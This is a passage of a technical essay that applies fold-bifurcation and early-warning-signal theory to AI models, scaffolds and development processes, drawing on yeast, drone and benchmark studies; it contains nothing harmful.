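# Stable states, restoring forces and hysteresis across separately trained AI models

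## What a fold bifurcation requires

A tipping point is a condition at which a small further change in circumstances moves a system into a very different state, often one that is hard to leave. The usual examples are collapsing fish stocks, lakes that turn from clear to murky, and ocean currents that might shut down. Such systems can look much the same until shortly before they shift, so ecologists and climate scientists look for early-warning signals. These are changes in the size and duration of a system's fluctuations that appear while its average still looks healthy. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the idea across fields from epilepsy to finance. Most of the theory is based on the fold bifurcation, the point at which a stable state and an unstable one merge and vanish as conditions change, forcing the system into another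 state.

People now also speak of tipping points in artificial intelligence. They apply the term to a single trained model, to a model inside a scaffold (the software that gives it memory, tools and repeated steps), and to the whole process by which a developer produces successive models. None of these obviously resembles a fish stock. This year's fish are the parents of next year's, but a new AI model often starts training from freshly drawn random weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts) rather than from its predecessor's. One equation is enough to work out what would have to be true of AI systems for early-warning theory to apply to them.

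### An equation with two stable states

Let x be a state variable, a quantity whose next value depends on its present value while outside conditions stay fixed. Let r be a control parameter, an outside condition that someone sets or that drifts slowly. The equation is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

The left side is the rate at which x changes. On the right, the term x is a positive feedback that pushes the system away from zero, and −x³ keeps x bounded.

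When r = 0, the speed is zero at x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1. A system at −0.9 has a speed of −0.17 and one at −1.1 has a speed of +0.23, so both move back to −1. This makes −1 a stable state, a value to which the system returns after a small disturbance. By symmetry, +1 is also stable. The state at zero is unstable, because a system at 0.1 has a speed of about +0.1 and moves away from zero to +1. Zero is therefore the boundary between the two stable states. Systems that start below it end at −1, and those that start above it end at +1. A system with two stable states under the same outside conditions is called bistable.

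Resting points satisfy r = x³ − x. If r rises slowly while the system rests in the lower stable state, that state moves up and the unstable state moves down until they meet at the local peak of x³ − x. The slope there is zero, so 3x² − 1 = 0, which gives x = −1/√3 ≈ −0.577 and r ≈ 0.385. Above that value of r, the lower state no longer exists, and the system moves to the upper one. The upper state disappears at a mirror-image fold at r ≈ −0.385.

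One equation can model both fish stocks and ice sheets because different systems behave similarly close to a fold. For this reason, Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) chose almost the same cubic for their simulations in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*. The similarity is weaker far from the fold.

### Recovery rate, autocorrelation and variance

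Suppose something knocks the system a small distance y away from its stable state x*. Substituting x = x* + y into the equation and dropping the terms in y² and y³ leaves

dy/dt = −λy, with λ = 3x*² − 1

The disturbance dies away exponentially at the recovery rate λ. At the fold, 3x² equals 1, so λ is zero and the restoring force, which pulls a disturbed system back, is gone. Critical slowing down is the fall of λ towards zero as the system approaches the fold. Scheffer and colleagues define λ with a minus sign, so in their review it rises to zero.

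Researchers can measure the recovery rate λ without pushing the system, because real systems constantly receive small random shocks. After one unit of time, a fraction e^(−λ) of any deviation remains. New shocks are unrelated to the old deviation, so the correlation between one observation and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is also e^(−λ).

If shocks add variance at a rate σ² per unit of time, and recovery removes it at a rate of 2λ times the current variance, the two rates balance when the variance equals σ²/(2λ). When recovery is weaker, λ is smaller and the effects of past shocks accumulate, so the variance is larger. The values along the lower branch are as follows.

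| r | Lower stable state | Unstable state | Recovery rate λ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 1 | no finite value |

Most of the rise in autocorrelation comes in the last fifth of the distance to the fold. At r = 0.2, more than halfway there, the autocorrelation has risen only from 0.14 to 0.27. The state has moved from −1 to −0.63 by r = 0.38, which gives little hint that it will jump to a positive value at the next step.

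Variance can rise more noticeably than autocorrelation. When Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population and raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90, while the standard deviation grew more than fivefold. But variance also rises when the shocks get bigger, even if recovery is unchanged. The autocorrelation in this simple model does not depend on the shock size σ, so it is stronger evidence of slower recovery.

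The autocorrelation between observations T units apart is e^(−λT), so it depends on how often someone looks. At r = 0.3 it is 0.42 for observations one unit apart but 0.01 for observations five units apart. At r = 0.38 the values are 0.83 and 0.39. Someone who looked only every five units would see almost no rise until very late.

The discrete-time version suits a succession of AI models better than the continuous one, with each model as one step. Let yₙ be the deviation at step n. A fraction a of it carries over to the next step, and each step adds an independent shock of variance σ². The lag-1 autocorrelation is then a, and the variance settles at σ²/(1 − a²).

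Both variance formulas hold only while the fluctuations are small compared with the distance to the unstable state. With σ = 0.03, the standard deviation at r = 0.3 is about 0.02 and the unstable state is 0.45 away. At r = 0.38, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the unstable state is 0.11 away, so a chance run of noise in one direction can push the system past it before r reaches the fold. Clarke and colleagues stopped their simulated sweeps at nine tenths of the distance to the fold, partly to keep such early jumps out of their results.

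### The way back

Once r passes 0.385, the system rises from −0.58 to the upper state, at about 1.15. If r is then lowered to 0.3, where the system was previously in the lower state, it stays in the upper state, at 1.13. It is still there at r = 0, with a value of 1. The upper state vanishes only when r falls below −0.385, and the system then drops from 0.58 to −1.15.

The system's present state therefore depends on its history as well as on r. At r = 0, for example, it may be at −1 or at +1. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Its width, the distance between the value of r at which the system jumps up and the value at which it jumps down, is 0.77 here. If a capability or behaviour in an AI system appeared through a fold, restoring the conditions that held just before it appeared will not remove it.

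### The checklist

A system that gives early warning of a fold, in the way the equation does, has all of the following:

1. A state variable, whose next value depends on its present value while outside conditions stay fixed.
2. A control parameter that moves slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover.
3. A restoring force that brings the system back after a small disturbance, at a rate that weakens towards zero as the threshold comes nearer.
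4. A second stable state under the same outside conditions.
5. Different thresholds on the way up and on the way down.

A system can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. Autocorrelation and variance depend on the state variable, the restoring force and the slow drift, but they do not directly show whether a second stable state exists. If each model is trained from scratch and no run influences the next, deviations in benchmark scores do not carry over from one model to the next, even though a plot of scores against release date resembles a time series. The autocorrelation is then zero however near a threshold may be. Hysteresis has to be tested separately, for instance by raising and then lowering some condition while a neural network trains.

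Clarke and colleagues tested how slowly conditions must change for early-warning indicators to work. They defined ε as the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which its conditions change. For each value of ε, they simulated 5,000 runs that drifted towards the fold, along with runs whose control parameter stayed fixed, and measured how well a rising trend in variance or autocorrelation distinguished the two. Their score, the area under the curve (AUC), is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The indicators had skill only when ε was below about 0.1, and a poor choice of the time window for computing them could push that limit below 0.01. For the Atlantic overturning circulation, a standard candidate for tipping, they crudely estimate ε at between 0.3 and 6, which is too high for the indicators to work. Anyone who claims an early warning for AI needs to know how quickly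 conditions such as training compute are changing and how quickly a deviation from trend would die away.

### Yeast that met the requirements

Few experiments have come close to showing all of these requirements in a real system. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012), a study of baker's yeast, is the clearest example.

Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their cell walls, so each cell lives partly on sugar that its neighbours have released. A sparse population grows slowly because each cell has few neighbours to supply it. In the experiment, growth per cell was about 40% higher at intermediate densities than at low ones. This cooperation corresponds to the positive feedback term x in the equation, and crowding and competition for food correspond to −x³.

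Every day the experimenters moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium with 2% sucrose and let it regrow. A dilution factor of 750 means that one part in 750 was transferred. Dilution, which acts as a death rate, was the control parameter, and cell density was the state variable. Each day's culture grew from the previous day's cells, so each density physically depended on the one before it.

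To find the stable and unstable states, Dai and colleagues started cultures at a wide range of densities under eight dilution factors and tracked them daily. At a dilution factor of 250, every population reached a healthy density. Between 500 and 1,600, cultures converged on a stable density if they started above a critical density and died out if they started below it. Among replicates that started close to the critical density, some survived and others did not. As dilution increased, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until the two met, and beyond that point every population collapsed. Dai and colleagues measured the bifurcation diagram directly, whereas most earlier work had inferred it from a model.

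They also tested the restoring force with a large disturbance. After the cultures had settled for four days, they added 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, but at higher ones the same shock drove the cultures below the critical density and they went extinct. This is expected, since the gap between the stable and unstable states narrows as the dilution factor rises.

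To measure the statistical signals, they let at least 46 replicate populations per condition settle, then recorded five days of ordinary fluctuations. As the populations got closer to the fold, the standard deviation more than doubled and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold. Both started to climb around a dilution factor of 1,000. The autocorrelation time, which in theory equals 1/λ, rose from less than two days to more than a week at dilution factors above 1,200. This corresponds to λ falling from above 0.5 per day to below 0.14, and lag-1 autocorrelation rising from under 0.61 to over 0.87. A separate fit of how fast populations returned to their stable density showed the same slowing. Skewness (the lopsidedness of the fluctuations), another proposed warning sign, showed no systematic change.

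The experimenters held each dilution factor constant and never swept it up and back down, so they inferred the hysteresis from their map of stable states. On that map, a population collapses somewhere near a dilution factor of 1,600, but a sparse population of survivors regrows only if the factor falls to somewhere between 500 and 250. (A culture with no cells left does not regrow at any setting.) The exact position of the fold is also uncertain. A later yeast study, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, found survival at 1,400 and extinction at 1,600, and a fitted growth model put the tipping point at about 1,505. Recovery slows near a fold, which warns of the collapse but also makes the stable state hard to measure.

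The statistical trends themselves look solid, since *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* reproduced them from the same data. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, count the experiment among the best demonstrations that a fold can occur in a living system with a detectable warning, at least when the experimenter has enough samples, replicates and controls. Replicates would be the expensive requirement for frontier AI models, because training forty-six copies of one would cost far more than growing forty-six yeast cultures.

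### Abrupt changes without a fold

A sudden jump in a graph is weak evidence for a fold, because several other mechanisms also produce jumps. The simplest is a sudden change in the conditions. If a developer uses ten times as much training compute for the next model, a capability that grows smoothly with compute will still appear to jump.

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping at a bifurcation from two other kinds. One is noise-induced tipping, in which a chance fluctuation pushes the system across the boundary while its original stable state still exists. In the cubic equation at r = 0.3, a single upward shock of more than 0.45 is enough. Because the control parameter does not change, the recovery rate stays at 0.86 before the system tips, and autocorrelation shows no trend.

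Rate-induced tipping occurs when the stable state moves too fast for the system to follow. If the stable state moves at a steady speed v, the system trails it by a distance v/λ, where λ is the recovery rate. If λ is 2 and the system tips once it trails by more than 1 unit, then it tips only at speeds above 2. A stable state exists at every moment, λ never changes, and the autocorrelation stays at 0.14. This case deserves some attention in AI, where inputs grow quickly, because moving through the same conditions more slowly would have avoided the jump.

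Some true bifurcations also give the wrong signal. Boettiger and colleagues describe a population model with chaotic dynamics in which rising predation leads abruptly to extinction and the variance falls beforehand. Anyone relying on rising variance as the warning sign would wrongly conclude that the risk of extinction was falling.

The opposite error, slowing down without a fold, is probably the more tempting one. Change a single term in the equation, to

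dx/dt = r − 0.2x − x³

and the positive feedback is gone. For each value of r there is now exactly one resting point, and it is always stable. Yet as r rises from −1 to 0 the lag-1 autocorrelation climbs from 0.06 to 0.82, practically the same height that the original equation reached just short of its fold. The reason is general for equations of this form: the slope of the stable state against r equals 1/λ. A state that responds steeply to its conditions is for that very reason a state that recovers slowly. Here x passes quickly but smoothly through zero, the autocorrelation comes down again on the other side, and if r turns back the system retraces its path.

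*Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues, 2013) found this in a standard model of grazed vegetation. The study raised the grazing pressure at three values of the carrying capacity, the amount of vegetation the land can support. A capacity of 10 gave a fold, 5.2 gave a sharp but continuous drop, and 2 gave a gradual decline with no bifurcation. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the last. They also rose before a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to oscillations, and before a transcritical one, where the stable state declines until it meets another resting point and the two exchange stability. The paper concluded that these signals mark growing sensitivity to disturbance and cannot identify what kind of change is coming. Distinguishing a fold from a steep but continuous change requires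 starting the system from different states under the same conditions, as the yeast experimenters did, or reversing the change in the control parameter and checking whether the system returns along a different path.

Even where slowing down occurs, it may not help with prediction. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed three models of honeybee colonies and found that all of them collapse through a transcritical bifurcation, which produces slowing down without a fold. In simulations of one model, a year of observations gave no lasting significant signal, and with very long records the signal took about 1,600 days to appear. They also tested daily temperature records from ten real hives, five of which had a mite infestation and eventually collapsed. The AUC was 0.48 for autocorrelation and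 0.32 for variance, no better than guessing. An analyst who had watched only the five hives that collapsed would often have seen these indicators rise as predicted, but they rose in healthy hives too. Average temperature did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.57. Ten hives are too few to estimate any of these values precisely.

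## Choosing the system and its state variable

Before testing for an AI tipping point, researchers have to specify whether the system expected to tip is the model, the model with its scaffold, or the development process. These systems change on different timescales and differ in what they retain from one moment to the next.

| System | Time axis | What persists | A disturbance | What could pull it back |
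|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model during training | Training steps | Weights, and the optimizer's running averages | Noise added to the weights, or a batch of bad data | Further training on the original data |
| Finished model with frozen weights | None of its own | Weights, unchanged | An edit to the weights | Nothing inside the model |
| Model with scaffold | Steps of one run | Conversation history, notes, files, the state of the task | A false note or a failed tool call | Checks against the instructions, tests or surroundings |
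| Development process | Generations, or calendar time | Code, data, staff, chips, know-how, revenue | A failed training run, or the loss of key staff | Hiring, imitation of rivals, extra spending |

The last column lists candidates only. Whether any of them brings the system back is a matter for experiment.

The model takes up two rows because training it and using it are different processes. During training, each step makes a small change to the weights, calculated to reduce the error. The next weights therefore depend on the present ones, and further training may undo a small disturbance. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights, and the model becomes a fixed function that turns an input text into probabilities for the next piece of text. If two people ask it questions in separate conversations, the second answer does not depend on the first. If someone adds random noise to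 the frozen weights, the noise neither grows nor fades, so its recovery rate is zero. The recovery rate is also zero at a fold, but that is because a restoring force has disappeared, whereas the frozen weights had none to begin with.

Some dynamics appear as soon as a model's output becomes its input. A language model generates one token at a time and processes all the text so far before adding the next, so the text is a state variable until the answer ends. A scaffold extends this memory over many steps, so a mistake in step 3 can affect step 40 unless a step in between corrects it.

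### A machine with a real restoring force

A quadrotor is a small drone with four propellers. Its controller keeps it from tumbling by comparing its motion with a target and adjusting the rotor speeds many times a second. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) damaged one drone's propeller blades in steps and flew it 247 times to see whether warning signs appear before such a machine fails. Blade damage was the control parameter, rotor speed was the state variable, and the controller supplied the restoring force.

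The drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% when the flight was demanding. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the rotor speeds rose before the drone lost control. An autocorrelation value picked at random from the flights with 10% damage had a 0.59 probability of exceeding one from the undamaged flights, where 0.5 would mean no difference. At 15% damage, the probability was 0.76.

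A similar drone with different flight software could still hover at 55% damage. Van Beers and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the software, so the threshold was a property of the drone and its controller together. An AI model's threshold may likewise depend on its scaffold, so the same weights could recover from an error in one scaffold and fail in another. The researchers suggest aircraft, reactors and self-driving cars as further uses but tested only drones. They did not look for a second stable state or for hysteresis, and slowing down also precedes instabilities other than folds.

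Tracking only how well a system performs can miss weak recovery. In a follow-up, *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller balancing a pole upright on a moving cart, and strengthened the force that topples the pole. Between half and twice the normal force, the average error in the pole's angle changed little, staying between 0.002 and 0.003 radians, while the autocorrelation of the force driving the cart rose from 0.73 to 0.79. At three times the normal force, the pole fell in 98% of the runs.

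Even on machines like these, the method gives no warning of a sudden fault and needs a healthy period for comparison. In real flights, a drone that had lost about 15% of one rotor's thrust showed no apparent difference from a healthy one while hovering, but it did when flying figures of eight. The choice of variable also matters. Van Beers and colleagues used rotor speed because it reflects both the controller's corrections and the drone's response, and they call finding such a variable an open problem for many real systems.

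### When every member of the system is replaced

An experiment can use the same drone throughout, but a development process soon replaces its models. Ecologists face a similar difficulty with fish stocks, because every fish dies within some years while the stock persists through reproduction. They therefore use the size of the stock as the state variable, which is a property of the population rather than of any one fish.

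Long-lived individuals can make a population look more stable than it is. A stand of old trees that no longer produces seedlings will still look like a forest for decades. The ecologists Connell and Sousa therefore asked in 1983 that a stable state last for at least one complete turnover, staying the same while all the original individuals die and are replaced. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, applied this rule to 35 experiments. They divided the time each experiment ran undisturbed by the life span of its longest-lived species, and required a result of at least 1. Thirteen experiments showed alternative stable states, eight showed none, and 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short.

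The yeast cultures passed this test easily. After a culture was diluted by a factor of 750 and regrew to the same density, only about one cell in 750 had been carried over from the previous day.

To apply the rule to AI development, an observer must decide which part turns over most slowly. Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months but keeps its main training dataset for three years. If a capability survives one change of model, the same dataset may simply have produced it again. To show that the process sustains the capability, an observer would have to follow it for at least three years, or six generations. If a few engineers hold the relevant knowledge and stay for ten years, even three years is too short.

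A model that starts from random weights inherits nothing directly from its predecessor, so any continuity between them has to come through data, code, people or money.

Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003) point out in *Alternative Stable States in Ecology* that a new state must also last without continued manipulation. Suppose each new model acquires a skill only because the developer pays for special training in it. If the system is only the model, the training is an outside manipulation that maintains the skill. If the system includes the developer, and the skill earns the revenue that pays for the training, the training is part of a feedback inside the system. Both descriptions can be correct, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the payments stop.

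### Why compute is usually a control parameter

Beisner and colleagues picture a system as a ball in a landscape of valleys. Moving the ball represents a change in the state variable, and reshaping the landscape represents a change in a parameter. They treat quantities that respond quickly to feedback from the rest of the system as variables, and those that respond very slowly or not at all as parameters.

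The same quantity can be a parameter or a state variable, depending on the system. In a fishery where boats catch fish at a fixed rate regardless of how many are left, fishing pressure is a parameter. If crews stay in port when fish become scarce, fishing pressure also depends on the stock, so it is a second state variable.

Training compute works the same way. In a single training run, the developer sets the compute budget and the weights do not affect it, so compute is a control parameter. Over several years, however, better models may bring in revenue that pays for more compute, so compute may be a state variable of the development process. Any fold model of AI capability, including those already published, depends on which description it adopts.

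This affects how to read a plot of benchmark score against compute. Each point usually comes from a separate model, trained from its own random weights with its own amount of compute, so no model moved along the curve from one point to the next. The plot is a response curve, which shows where the system ends up for each value of the control parameter. A steep section means that the end point is sensitive to compute, which can happen without a jump between states, as in the equation without positive feedback.

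A fold would need two stable outcomes at the same compute, with the starting point determining which one a model reaches. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives a hint of this, reporting scores that fall into a high and a low group when only the random seed changes.

### Six candidate variables

Six quantities could plausibly serve as the state variable. Two come from training, namely the weights and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Benchmark scores are the most familiar candidate. The fourth is a model's task time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The fifth is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The last is know-how, which is what a developer's staff have learned about building models.

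A good state variable meets three conditions. Its next value depends on its present value, an experimenter can displace it while holding the control parameter fixed, and its scale preserves the dynamics, so that a change in the numbers reflects a change in the system.

| Candidate | Does the next value depend on the present one? | Can it be displaced with the control parameter fixed? | Does the scale preserve the dynamics? |
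|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes during training; constant afterwards | Yes, by adding noise | Yes, but there may be billions of them, and different settings can produce the same behaviour |
| Loss | Partly, as a summary of the weights | Yes, by moving the weights | Mostly, though an average can hide a change in one skill |
| Benchmark score | Only through the model or process behind it | Only by changing the model or scaffold | Poorly near 0% and 100%, and not at all with a pass mark |
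| Task time horizon | Only through the model or process behind it | Only by changing the model or scaffold | Better after taking logarithms |
| Epoch's index | Only through the model or process behind it | Only by changing the model or scaffold | Roughly, within one edition of the index |
| Know-how | Plausibly yes | Yes, for instance if staff leave | Unknown, because it has no agreed unit |

Weights are the best state variable for a model in training. For the development process, know-how has the right structure, because this year's methods build on last year's and an organisation can lose them. Know-how is hard to measure, but one proxy is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Scores and indices are better treated as measurements of something else. A developer who sees a poor coding score may put more effort into coding for the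 next model, so that the next score depends on the present one. But this dependence comes from the developer's response and disappears if the developer ignores the score.

### What a scale can do to the warning signs

Suppose an observer can see only a measurement z that rises smoothly with the state x. A small deviation y from the stable state appears in z as y multiplied by the local slope of the measurement curve. While the stable state stays fixed, that slope is constant, so the deviation in z decays at the same rate λ as y. A smooth, strictly rising scale therefore preserves the stable states and their recovery rates, but it multiplies the variance by the square of the slope. As the stable state drifts along the curve, the slope changes, which changes the variance in z even if the recovery rate stays the same.

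Benchmark scores have this problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind Epoch's index. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope of the curve at score s is αs(1 − s), which is 0.0475α at a score of 5% and 0.25α at 50%. As models improve from 5% to 50%, the standard deviation of their scores rises more than fivefold even if the fluctuations in capability stay the same size, and an analyst could mistake this rise for an early warning.

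The autocorrelation can mislead in the same direction. Suppose half of each model's deviation passes to the next model (a carry-over coefficient φ of 0.5), and the deviations in α(C − D) have a standard deviation of 0.2. On a test of 100 questions, chance adds independent noise to each score. The measured lag-1 autocorrelation is then 0.08 for models that score about 5% and 0.25 for models that score about 50%, only because the test is more sensitive at the higher score. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that questions of similar difficulty give a sensitive test over a narrow range of capability, while questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range with more noise.

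Time horizons distort the scale differently. Ho and colleagues fitted the horizon in minutes as exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability, so a model whose capability is 0.1 above trend has a horizon 45% above trend. That gap is 27 minutes when the trend is one hour and about four and a half hours when it is ten hours. Progress alone would therefore steadily increase the variance in hours. Taking logarithms removes this effect, as far as the formula holds. Capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85).

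Epoch's index avoids the worst of these distortions. Its units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, but shifting or stretching a scale evenly does not affect the autocorrelation. Refitting is more of a concern, because new models and benchmarks can slightly change the values of old models. All deviations should therefore come from the same edition. The index also reduces many skills to a single number. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on an image-understanding benchmark, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If the lead passes from one developer to another, part of the apparent deviation from trend may come from this difference in specialisation.

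The record of the best score so far has a more serious flaw, because it cannot fall. If a developer withdrew whatever had produced a capability and its next ten models all lacked that capability, the record would not change, so the capability would appear permanent no matter how quickly it had vanished.

Successive values of a record are also correlated even when the models' scores are independent. Suppose each model's score is an independent draw, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Across many repeated histories, the correlation between the record after n models and the record after n + 1 models is √[n(n + 2)/((n + 1)(n + 3))]. This is 0.61 for n = 1, 0.85 for n = 5 and 0.92 for n = 10. It rises towards 1, as the autocorrelation does before a fold, although no model influences any other. The frontier trend that Ho and colleagues report, 0.55 capability units a year, uses only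 models that were the best at their release. That is reasonable for measuring the pace of progress, but a series used to measure recovery has to include the models that fell short.

### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the metric?

A dispute about large language models also centres on the effect of the scale. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities. People sometimes cite these results as evidence that AI has tipping points.

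In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the suddenness might come from the metric. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that measures such as exact-match accuracy jumped while the underlying probabilities improved smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰, which rises from 0.1% at p = 0.5 to only 2.8% at p = 0.7, then to 35% at p = 0.9 and 82% at p = 0.98. The ability seems to appear late and suddenly on a plot of exact matches, though the model was improving throughout. A pass mark is even worse, because it assigns the same value to every state on the same side of it.

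Later work supports part of this explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, accepts that the choice of metric accounts for some reported cases. But it also cites several studies that found sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, tracked continuous statistics such as word length and vocabulary during training and found that several changed abruptly at the same time, which a pass mark cannot easily explain.

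For testing claims that an ability appeared suddenly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous score where possible, separating tasks by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. A smooth loss curve does not rule out a jump in one skill, because the loss is averaged over all kinds of text.

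This dispute has limited bearing on whether a fold exists. Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes, so their plots are response curves whichever metric is correct. A jump within one training run is more relevant, because the weights form a state variable and the change happens over time. But a jump in one direction does not show that the old and new states are both stable under the same training conditions.

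### One model, two systems, two scores

Even with a sound metric, a score depends on what the observer counts as part of the system. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The model needs a harness to pass it game frames and send its actions back to the game. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

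The harnesses differed in what persisted between steps. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and compressed long histories so Astra could reuse earlier work. The same weights therefore had different state variables under the two harnesses.

The harness also changed how much the model's score varied with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize ran each harness at six effort levels. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

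OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model two months before, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it explains the change in settings in detail, and ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this effect.

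Comparing scores from different harnesses can create a jump between generations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in the news site's own coverage, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both on that harness.

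That is still a large rise, but the percentage scale may make it look more abrupt than it was. GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, scored 0.4%. The log-odds scale undoes the sigmoid by taking the logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 100%. On that scale, the steps from 0.4% to 7.8% and from 7.8% to 62.7% are both 3.0 units. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency relative to people rather than a share of correct answers, so the log-odds are only a rough guide. Switching Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter at maximum effort raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%, a step of 3.7 units, which is larger than either change of model.

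## Measuring recovery from one model generation to the next

Scores rise from one model to the next mainly because developers use more compute and find better methods. To study recovery, an observer has to subtract that expected rise and follow what remains. Let d(n) be the deviation of generation n, meaning its score minus the score that its training compute and release date would predict. A negative d means that the model fell short. The simplest description of what happens next is

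d(n+1) = φ d(n) + e(n+1)

This is the discrete-time equation from the first section, with the carry-over coefficient φ in place of a. The term e(n+1) is the new, independent shock, with mean zero and variance σ².

When a model is 10 points below trend, on a scale where a point means the same at every level, the next model should be on trend if φ is 0, 5 points below if φ is 0.5, and 9 points below if φ is 0.9.

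| Carry-over φ | Expected shortfall of the next three models | Recovery rate per generation, −ln φ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | infinite | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.3 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 1 | no finite value |

If successive models approached a fold, φ would rise towards 1, and each failure would impair more of the models after it.

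Calculating d requires an estimate of the trend. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted one to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It converted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to log-odds and regressed the result on release period, developer and the logarithm of training compute. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. A model's own deviation is the part of its log-odds that the regression did not explain.

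These deviations were large. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after allowing for who made each model and when. That is a gap of 1.27 in log-odds. If the deviations follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.5. A model with an expected score of 50% would then score 38% if it fell one standard deviation short, so a shortfall of 10 points is not unusual.

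The prediction should include compute if the study asks whether models inherit anything from each other, but not if it asks whether the development process corrects itself, since extra spending may be how it does so. For example, a developer that responds to a weak model by doubling the compute budget for the next one will see its scores recover. If the prediction includes compute, that recovery disappears from d, because the larger budget also raises the expected score.

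### What happens to the warning signs when nothing carries over

Autocorrelation gives no warning of a threshold when models inherit nothing from their predecessors, because φ is then 0 and the equation reduces to d(n+1) = e(n+1). Successive values of e are independent. A change in outside conditions may make e larger or smaller, but it cannot make one value depend on another, even close to a threshold.

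This holds even if there is a real fold inside every training run. Suppose the cubic equation from the first section governs each run, and each generation trains at a slightly higher r. Within a run, disturbances fade more slowly as r approaches the fold. But the next run starts from new random weights, so a disturbance still fading when the last run ended has no influence on it. Someone who compares only the finished models sees each deviation vanish within one generation, which looks like instantaneous recovery.

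The spread of the scores could still change. In the same example, if each run lasts long enough to settle, the variance among finished models rises about tenfold between r = 0 and r = 0.38. An analyst could look for this increase by training many copies that differ only in their random seed. But a wider spread would not identify a fold, because variance also rises before steep but smooth changes.

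### The slope of −1

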